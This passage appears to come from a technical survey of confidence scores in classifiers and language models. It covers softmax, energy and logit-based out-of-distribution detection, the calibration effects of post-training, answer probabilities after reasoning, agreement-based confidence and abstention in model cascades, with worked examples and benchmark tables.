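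With ten classes, L = 10 and cos θ = 0.9, the MSP is 0.9996. Halving L lowers it to 0.946, and then reducing cos θ to 0.4 lowers it to 0.589. The formula assumes that the class directions have unit length and are perfectly spread, and that the input is equally far from all the other classes.

Pearce and colleagues demonstrated the filtering with digits shrunk to 9 × 9 black-or-white pixels. They gave a network 2^27 random patterns, about 134 million, and looked at the ones it classified with the highest confidence. These were noisy but had recognisable parts of digits.

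### Four causes of failure

Pearce and colleagues describe four reasons why the MSP can fail to flag an unfamiliar input:

- **Saturation.** The MSP rounds to exactly 1 for many familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so they tie.
- **Extrapolation.** An unfamiliar input lands further from the class boundaries than most training examples do, where the softmax is even more confident.
- **Conflation with ambiguity.** Some familiar inputs are ambiguous and rightly have a low MSP. A threshold low enough to accept them also accepts more unfamiliar inputs.
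- **Feature overlap.** The network gives a familiar and an unfamiliar input the same final-layer features. No score computed from those features can then tell them apart.

To estimate how much each cause matters, they trained a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. They compared softmax scores with a density score, which measures how common an input's final-layer features are among the training examples. The density score can flag any input outside the training clusters, including those far from a boundary between classes, which softmax scores miss.

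| Training data | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, density | Points lost to extrapolation and ambiguity | Points lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 87.4% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 90.7% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 87.7% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

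The 4.2 points are the density score's improvement over an entropy score, which averaged 88.4%. Entropy uses all the class probabilities and did slightly better than the MSP. Saturation did not reduce performance in these tests. The 7.4 points are the density score's remaining shortfall, so they include any error from flaws in the density estimate. A better estimate would move some of those points from overlap to extrapolation and ambiguity. The split is therefore rough, but it is evidence against the common view that extrapolation is the main problem.

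A network pretrained on ImageNet did much better. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned an EfficientNet-B1 on satellite images, cancer slides, pets, flowers and bean plants, again using each set as unfamiliar data for the others. The mean AUROC was 99.0% for the MSP and 100.0% for the density score. The researchers credit pretraining with reducing the overlap in features. But the two experiments used different networks and datasets, and telling a pet from a cancer slide is easy, so the rise from 87.7% to 99.0% can't all be attributed to pretraining.

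### What the softmax discards

Two-class logits of (10, 8) and (2, 0) both give an MSP of 0.881, because the softmax depends only on the difference. If logits are generally larger on familiar inputs, that lost information could help to detect unfamiliar ones. Two scores keep it. The maximum-logit score is simply the top logit M, which is 10 for the first input and 2 for the second. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed, uses the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

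negative energy = ln Σ_k e^(z_k)

This is 10.13 for (10, 8) and 2.13 for (2, 0). A higher value suggests a more familiar input.

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives ln MSP = M − negative energy. The negative energy is therefore M plus ln(1/MSP), which is at most ln K. When the MSP is close to 1, the negative energy and M are nearly identical. For two inputs with the same M, the negative energy is higher for the more ambiguous one. Logits of (10, 10), for example, have a negative energy of 10.69, against 10.00 for (10, 0). This makes sense for detecting unfamiliar inputs, since strong evidence for two known classes suggests a familiar kind of image. A score for detecting mistakes should rank these two inputs in the opposite order, because the classifier is more likely to be wrong about the ambiguous one.

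In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with two CIFAR-100 images, one classified correctly and one badly misclassified. Their MSPs were 1.0 and 0.998, and their negative energies were 32.49 and 14.08. The energies are further apart than the MSPs, but the MSP also puts both pairs in the right order, and AUROC measures only order.

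Liu and colleagues argue that energy is a better score in theory because it follows the probability density of the inputs, but ordinary training does not guarantee that it will. Adding a constant to all of one input's logits leaves its probabilities and training loss unchanged but raises its negative energy by that constant. Two networks could therefore have identical probabilities and losses while their energies rank the same inputs in opposite orders. A trained network has to be tested to see whether its energy tracks how familiar an input is.

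In Liu and colleagues' tests on a CIFAR-10 network, energy's advantage over the MSP depended on the measure. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the average share of unfamiliar images accepted across six collections fell from 51.0% with the MSP to 33.0% with energy. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six collections, from 88.5% to 85.2% on textures and from 91.9% to 91.0% on house numbers.

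### Many similar classes

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed the maximum-logit score for classifiers with many similar classes in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. Suppose a photograph of a terrier has logits of 12 for three similar breeds and zero for the other 997 classes. Its maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.333. An unfamiliar photograph with one logit of 7 and 999 zeros has an MSP of 0.523, so the MSP ranks it as more familiar than the terrier. The maximum logit ranks the two correctly, because it is 12 for the terrier and 7 for the unfamiliar photograph.

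For a network trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, the mean AUROC rose from 76.0% with the MSP to 85.8% with the maximum logit. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it rose only from 90.08% to 90.22%. Much of the gain on Places365 came from artificial images. The AUROC rose from 72% to 98% for computer-generated blobs, but only from 61% to 64% for 69 kinds of scene outside the training classes. With ImageNet as the training data, one kind of random noise became harder to detect, and the AUROC fell from 89% to 79%.

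The maximum logit also suits photographs with several correct labels, such as a street with both a car and a dog. Softmax probabilities must sum to one, so a higher probability for one correct label leaves less for the others. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied a softmax to such a classifier to use the MSP, the AUROC fell by 19.6 points on the MS-COCO dataset.

### LogitGap

Liang, Hou and colleagues observed in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) that familiar images tend to have a higher top logit and lower other logits than unfamiliar images do. Their LogitGap score is the top logit minus the mean of the others. To leave out classes unrelated to the image, they average only the highest of the other logits, by default keeping the top 20% of classes. Results were stable between 20% and 50%.

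Adding a constant to every logit leaves LogitGap unchanged, so it doesn't recover the information that the softmax discards. The logits (10, 8) and (2, 0), for example, both score 2. With two classes, LogitGap ranks inputs exactly as the MSP does. With more classes, it differs from the MSP in how much the lower logits count. Averaging over all the other classes gives the same ranking as the MSP at a very high temperature, while keeping only the top two logits gives the gap between them.

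Liang and colleagues present a theorem that LogitGap is at least as good as the MSP at any temperature above 2(K−1). This can't hold in general if both scores have to accept the same share of familiar inputs. With three classes and a temperature of 10, suppose every familiar input has logits (5, 0, 0) and every unfamiliar one has (9.2, 8.2, 0). The MSPs are 0.452 and 0.434, so the MSP separates them perfectly. The LogitGap scores are 5.0 and 5.1, which is the wrong order. The case for LogitGap therefore rests on its test results:

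| Familiar data and network | Unfamiliar images | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | near | 88.0% | 87.5% | 87.6% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | far | 90.7% | 91.1% | 91.2% | 91.5% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes, CLIP | other objects | 90.3% | 90.1% | 89.1% | 91.4% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes, CLIP | other objects | 77.1% | 77.0% | 74.8% | 79.2% |

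The figures are mean AUROCs. For CIFAR-10, the near images are small photographs of other objects, and the far images are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. LogitGap has the highest average in every row, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. The choice of score matters less than the difficulty of the task, since every score's mean AUROC falls by at least 12 points from 100 classes to 1,000.

The maximum logit and energy do no better than the MSP in either CLIP row, although by Hendrycks and colleagues' argument their gains should be largest with 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the maximum logit and energy also accept 48% of unfamiliar images on average, compared with 37% for the MSP and 35% for LogitGap. Liu and colleagues had found a large improvement from energy on the same measure and familiar data, but with a different network and partly different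 unfamiliar images. An engineer therefore can't assume that a score that worked on one network will work on another.

Training on examples of unfamiliar images helped more than any of these scores. In the same CIFAR-10 tests, one network was trained to give equal probabilities to all classes on a separate collection of outside images. With the ordinary MSP, it accepted only 15% of unfamiliar images as familiar. The share was 2.5% for one of the near sets but 36% for the other, CIFAR-100.

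### Near and far inputs in recent comparisons

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) compared about twenty scores on tasks with 10 to 200 classes. They sorted the unfamiliar image collections into near, middle and far, using CLIP to measure each one's similarity to the training data. They also kept mistakes on familiar images separate, so that flagging one did not count as detecting an unfamiliar input.

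The MSP was among the best scores for detecting ordinary mistakes on both networks tested. For unfamiliar images, the best scores depended on the network. On a convolutional network trained from scratch, energy and the maximum logit were among the best for near images. Scores that use the geometry of the features, such as distance to the nearest class boundary or similarity to a typical class member, did better for middle and far images. On a pretrained vision transformer, scores based on the size of the network's gradients, or on how well a compressed version of the features reproduces the original, stayed competitive at every distance. With more classes and more distant images, fewer scores tied for best.

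These results are rankings, so they don't show how large the differences were. The study also used only two networks and small images.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that standard scores, including the MSP and energy, are worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs when all the training images come from one narrow domain, such as medical scans or industrial inspection. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite OpenMIBOOD, a 2025 benchmark of 14 medical datasets, in which scores based on features beat those based on probabilities in most cases.

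Images that seem unrelated to the training data can be as hard to reject as images that resemble it. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) found that, for a plant disease classifier, vehicles could be as hard to reject as flowers. The energy score worked better than maximum softmax probability in that test, and fine-tuning the network to separate the energies of familiar and unfamiliar images improved results further.

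### Estimating accuracy from the average MSP

Engineers often want to know how accurate a classifier is on new data before anyone has labelled those data. If the classifier is calibrated on them, its average MSP equals its accuracy, so engineers can use that average to estimate accuracy without labels. But *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) notes that many calibration methods do not reliably keep the two equal when the data change.

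*MANO* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely the average MSP followed accuracy across many changed datasets, using R², which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. For three networks on artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs, such as blurred or noisy ones, R² averaged 0.98. It averaged 0.44 on PACS, where networks face a different style of picture from the one they learned, such as sketches instead of photographs. For a ResNet-50 on PACS, it was 0.07.

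The average MSP can differ from the accuracy even when R² is 1. For example, R² would still be 1 if the average were always 20 points too high. Estimating accuracy precisely from the average MSP requires some labelled data from similar changes, to measure how far off the average is.

Xie and colleagues propose a replacement that uses all the class probabilities and, when the predictions are close to even, swaps the exponential in the softmax for a slower-growing function. Its R² averaged 0.89 on PACS. Using the slower function alone to compute the average MSP of a ResNet-18 made little difference, as R² fell from 0.59 to 0.57 on PACS and rose from 0.80 to 0.83 on another dataset.

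Average MSP can also become a poor estimate of accuracy when the proportion of each class changes. Suppose a network that classifies scans has a mean MSP of 0.90 on healthy patients and classifies 94% of them correctly, while on ill patients its mean MSP is 0.86 and it classifies 50% correctly. If 10% of patients are ill, the average MSP and the accuracy are both 89.6%. If half are ill, the average MSP is 88% but the accuracy is 72%. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) finds that confidence-based estimates perform poorly on imbalanced medical data for this kind of reason, and adjusts the confidence separately for each class.

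Inputs that belong to no known class cause a larger error, because the classifier is always wrong about them but its MSP is never below 1/K. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 91.1% of its test images correctly. If images of house numbers made up a fifth of its inputs, its accuracy would fall to 72.9%, while its average MSP would fall only from 0.949 to 0.919.

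## Language models: answer probabilities and correct answers

A language model usually gives its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones, but the training that turns it into a chat assistant tends to make those probabilities too high. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the final answer mostly reflects how well the answer fits that reasoning. Checking whether several sampled answers agree is then usually a better guide to whether the answer is correct, though it takes more compute.

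### Multiple choice: the whole vocabulary or only the letters

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, the probability of that letter can serve as the model's confidence. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) takes this probability from a softmax over the whole vocabulary, while *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) includes only the permitted answers.

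The choice can change both the confidence and the ranking of questions. In this example, every token not shown has a negligible probability:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 4 | 4 |
| Logit of B | 3 | 3.5 |
| Logits of C and D | 0 each | 0 each |
| Logit of "The" | 3.5 | 0 |
| Probability of A, whole vocabulary | 0.497 | 0.602 |
| Probability of A, letters only | 0.712 | 0.609 |

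On question 1, the model might start a sentence with "The" instead of giving a letter. This lowers the probability of A without favouring any other answer. Computing the softmax over the letters alone removes the term for "The" from the denominator, which raises the confidence on question 1 above that on question 2.

### Free text: wording and length

In free text, a token's probability also depends on how the model words its answer. When asked for the capital of France, a model might answer "Paris" with probability 0.55 and "The capital is Paris" with probability 0.45. The first token's MSP is then only 0.55, although both responses give the same answer.

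One solution is to show the model its own answer, ask whether that answer is correct, yes or no, and use the probability of "Y" as the confidence, as Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) do in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with length. If every token has a probability of 0.95, the product is 0.599 for ten tokens and 0.215 for thirty. Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities removes the effect of length and gives 0.95 in both cases. Some papers, including *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026), call the product the "maximum sequence probability" and abbreviate it to MSP, which is also the abbreviation for maximum softmax probability.

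However, the geometric mean can hide a single doubtful token. If a number has four tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.5 and 0.99, the mean is 0.83, although the third token is as likely to be wrong as right. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses the lowest token probability, here 0.5. A product of probabilities can't hide such a token, although the paper argues that it can, because a product never exceeds its smallest factor. But the product can't distinguish one doubtful token from many slightly doubtful ones. It is 0.485 for this number and 0.488 for fourteen tokens at 0.95 each.

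### How well answer probabilities predict correctness

Plaut and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that language models were well calibrated when trained only to predict text. Plaut and colleagues then tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, with two phrasings of the instructions. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, but their probabilities still helped to identify mistakes. These are five of the models:

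| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 69.4% | 63.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% | not available |

More accurate models tended to have a higher AUROC, with a correlation of 0.83 across the 14 models, though Mixtral was an exception. The MSP did better than the maximum logit on 10 of the 12 models whose logits were available.

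Plaut and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error, and concluded that calibration does not improve as models become more capable. The evidence is weak because the study included only 14 models. The correlation was −0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.67 to 0.36, so calibration error could fall substantially as accuracy rises.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested newer models on a four-choice version of SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) answered 63.7% correctly. Correcting its confidence meant dividing its logits by a temperature of 4.1. If an answer's logit is 4.1 above that of a single rival, this correction lowers the confidence from 0.984 to 0.731. After the correction, GPT-4o's ECE was 0.046 and its AUROC was 0.90. Google's Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC of only 0.62 on the same task.

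Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested nine open models that reason before answering, using the geometric mean of the final answer's token probabilities as the confidence. Its AUROC averaged 0.622, and its ECE was 0.147 on mathematics and 0.445 on science and general-knowledge questions. The largest model has 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger commercial models.

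### What further training does to confidence

Chat models go through instruction tuning and often preference training, which rewards the responses that people or other models prefer. Comparing a base model with its chat version shows the combined effect of these steps, not the effect of each one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), about 20% of the base Mistral 7B model's wrong answers had a probability above 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's wrong answers had a probability above 0.9.

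Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers favors overconfidence. Suppose two answers have a 60% and a 40% chance of being right. A model that picks them in those proportions is right 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16), while one that always picks the first is right 60% of the time. The average reward is therefore highest when the model gives the first answer a probability of 1, even though that answer has only a 60% chance of being right. Average cross-entropy, by contrast, is lowest when the model gives the answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

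Experiments are consistent with this account. *CARE-RFT* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-3B concentrated probability on a few tokens. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.210, compared with 0.125 when a constraint kept it closer to the original model. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more confident in its own responses. Correct responses still had a higher average probability than incorrect ones, so the probabilities kept some of the information needed to rank responses by correctness.

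The effect on ranking also depends on when confidence is measured. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model in three ways and tested each version on four sets of mathematics problems. Their confidence score is the average of −ln p over the most probable candidates for the next token. The score is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability, because p is then very small for the others.

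They used the score at the first token to predict whether the model would solve the problem, and the table shows the AUROC of these predictions. They also sampled many solutions and compared a majority vote among all of them with a vote among the most confident 10%.

| Further training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
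| Imitating a stronger model's correct solutions | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Feedback from a stronger model on each token | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on correctness | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |

After reinforcement learning, confidence before reasoning was worse than guessing, but confidence in finished solutions was the most useful of the four. The AUROC of 0.320 before reasoning means that the score tended to be higher on problems the model failed to solve. Reversing the ranking would give 0.680, the best value in that column, but an engineer would need labelled problems to know to reverse it. Two of the four problem sets have only 30 problems each, so the averages are somewhat uncertain.

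Filtering by confidence may work partly by removing long solutions. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined DeepConf, the filtering method from which Li and colleagues took their score, and found that much of its signal on the reasoning studied was an effect of length. A fair test of confidence filtering should therefore compare it with dropping the longest solutions.

Reinforcement learning can also make confidence more reliable if the reward accounts for calibration. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) reports that such training reduced the ECE on factual questions from 42.0% to 7.2% and raised the AUROC from 51.9% to 81.5%. On school mathematics problems, which the training did not include, the ECE fell from 32.2% to 3.2%, but the AUROC rose only from 53.8% to 66.7%. *RL-ARC* (2026) notes that earlier methods of this kind still tended to give high confidence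 to wrong answers on unfamiliar benchmarks.

### Answer probabilities after a chain of reasoning

If a model has just written "so the answer must be B", it will almost certainly give B as its answer, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Welch and colleagues call this implicit answer conditioning. The probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning before it, so it does not reflect the chance that the model would have reasoned its way to a different answer.

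For example, suppose a model's reasoning leads to A in 60% of its attempts at a question and to B in the other 40%, and the final letter always has a probability of 0.99. The MSP is then 0.99 on every attempt, but the probability of A averaged over all attempts is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.598. Averaging the MSP and averaging the probabilities give different results, as they did earlier, but here the randomness comes from the reasoning instead of the logits. How often sampled answers agree is an estimate of the averaged probability.

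Welch and colleagues tested models that answer questions about pictures. They measured how well each score ranks answers with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems:

| Version | Accuracy | PRR, answer probability | PRR, agreement of ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
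| Answers directly | 63.6% | 0.432 | 0.345 |
| Prompted to reason | 70.4% | 0.219 | 0.684 |
| Trained to reason | 80.3% | 0.011 | 0.767 |

Reasoning made the model more accurate but made its answer probabilities nearly useless for finding mistakes. When the model answered directly, its probabilities ranked answers better than agreement did.

To test the explanation, they took 3,900 answers to another set of questions, hid every mention of the final answer in the reasoning, and recalculated that answer's probability. The PRR rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for answering directly. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. This is strong evidence that mentions of the answer inflate its probability, at least on those questions.

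The probability of the final answer is not always close to 1. Welch and colleagues found that it was higher when the reasoning mentioned the answer more often, and lower after longer reasoning. *TERMINATOR* (2026) found that token confidence spikes where the final answer first appears in the reasoning, which can be well before the reasoning ends.

Agreement can also become a less reliable sign that an answer is correct. When the model had to name a pet's breed, prompting it to reason lowered the PRR of agreement from 0.525 to 0.264, and accuracy fell slightly.

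### Confident mistakes on questions the model can answer

A model can give a wrong answer and assign it high probability even though it answers the same question correctly under another phrasing. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues selected factual questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly when asked directly, then put a short introduction before each one. One introduction sounded like a child asking for help with a school project. The other described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test that Bob only needed to pass.

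Depending on the model and the confidence score used, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers caused by these introductions scored above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemma 2 27B's confidence in its wrong answers was about the same as the 9-billion-parameter version's, and sometimes slightly higher.

Confident mistakes recurred across the two introductions more often than expected by chance. For Mistral on one set of questions, 28% of the confident mistakes made under either introduction occurred under both, compared with 5% for random sets of mistakes of the same size.

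A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), tested whether the models had the right information in these cases. The researchers altered the models' internal activations to push them towards correct answers. This removed up to 22% of the mistakes on questions the models had answered correctly when asked directly, but less than 8% on questions they had consistently got wrong. High-certainty cases made up 9% to 43% of the mistakes on questions the models could answer.

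These percentages come from prompts chosen to cause mistakes, so they don't show how common the problem is in ordinary use. The study also counted any answer that differed from the reference answer as wrong. In the Alice and Bob prompt, the model is continuing a story about a student who may well get the answer wrong, so a high probability for a wrong answer could be a reasonable prediction of what Bob would say. The child's request for help is harder to explain this way.

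### Agreement, stated confidence and probes

Zollo and colleagues compared several ways to measure confidence across 36 combinations of models and tasks. A probe is a small model that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is correct.

| Confidence score | Responses per question | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole response | 1 | 0.655 | 0.197 |
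| Token probabilities, final answer | 1 | 0.622 | 0.296 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | 0.635 | 0.268 |
| Probe trained on correct answers | 1 | 0.732 | 0.051 |
| Probe trained on agreement | 1 | 0.708 | 0.084 |
| Agreement with 100 samples | about 100 | 0.836 | 0.090 |

Agreement ranked answers best, but it takes about a hundred times as much computation as a single response. It also fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. The probe trained on correct answers had the lowest calibration error but needed 400 labelled questions.

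The probe trained on agreement needs no labels. For each training question, the researchers sampled a response and checked whether a few further responses gave the same answer. Each check gives little information about its question, but over many questions the probe learns which internal activations go with frequent agreement. Once trained, the probe can be used without sampling further responses.

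Fitting a correction to token probabilities in the same way reduced their ECE to 0.069 but did not improve the ranking. When Zollo and colleagues fitted the correction on one set of mathematics problems and applied it to another, the ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 without it.

Stated confidence is useful when a company doesn't release its model's token probabilities, but it isn't simply a restatement of them. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B factual questions and had it choose a confidence level from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The average log-probability of the answer's tokens explained only 4.9% of the variance in the confidence stated in the same run. It explained 8.4% when the model rated its answers in a separate run, and six summaries of the log-probabilities together explained 10.0%.

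Random variation in the ratings can't account for such low figures, because the ratings from the two runs had a correlation of 0.63. However, the analysis looked for straight-line relationships, so it could understate a curved one. The model's activations just after the answer explained a further 38% of the variance. Average log-probability and stated confidence were both useful for finding mistakes, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.71 respectively. Since the two are only weakly related, combining them might work better than either alone.

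A model can also choose when to abstain. When Kumaran, Daw and colleagues let GPT-4o abstain, it did so on 56.6% of questions, but its accuracy rose only from 63.7% on all questions to 69.1% on those it answered. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a corrected confidence of about 77%. Its stated confidence helped predict when it would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities.

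A threshold on the token probabilities would probably have worked much better. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.90 implies about 94% accuracy at the same coverage. The comparison is rough, partly because the instructions included a misleading warning that some questions might have no correct option, which gave the model another reason to abstain.

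### Abstaining early in a cascade

A cascade saves money by sending each question to a small model first and passing it to a larger one only if the small model's confidence is low. In many cascades, only the last model can abstain. Zellinger and colleagues let the earlier models abstain too, by giving each one two confidence thresholds. An earlier model answers if its confidence is above the higher threshold, passes the question on if it is between the two, and abstains if it is below the lower one.

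Abstaining early makes sense when the large model would probably abstain as well. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a mistake, 0.3 for an abstention and 0.05 for running the large model. Suppose also that, on a very hard question, the large model would abstain 90% of the time and get 10% of its remaining answers wrong. Passing the question on then has an expected penalty of 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.33, which is more than the 0.3 for abstaining immediately.

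For multiple-choice questions, Zellinger and colleagues took the highest probability among the valid answer letters and calibrated it on about 300 examples. They tested 16 pairs of models on six benchmarks and averaged the results over different penalties for abstaining and different running costs. Early abstention reduced the overall loss, which combines mistakes, abstentions and running costs, by 2.2%. Running costs fell by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%, while abstentions rose by 4.1%.

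The benefit varied widely between pairs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, early abstention reduced the loss by 12.1% when Llama 1B passed questions to Llama 405B, but increased it by 11.8% when a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model passed them to a 72-billion-parameter one. With perfectly chosen thresholds, early abstention could never increase the loss, because setting the small model's abstention threshold to zero would turn early abstention off. The increase must therefore come from thresholds that did not suit the test questions, which is a risk when they are set using only about 300 examples.
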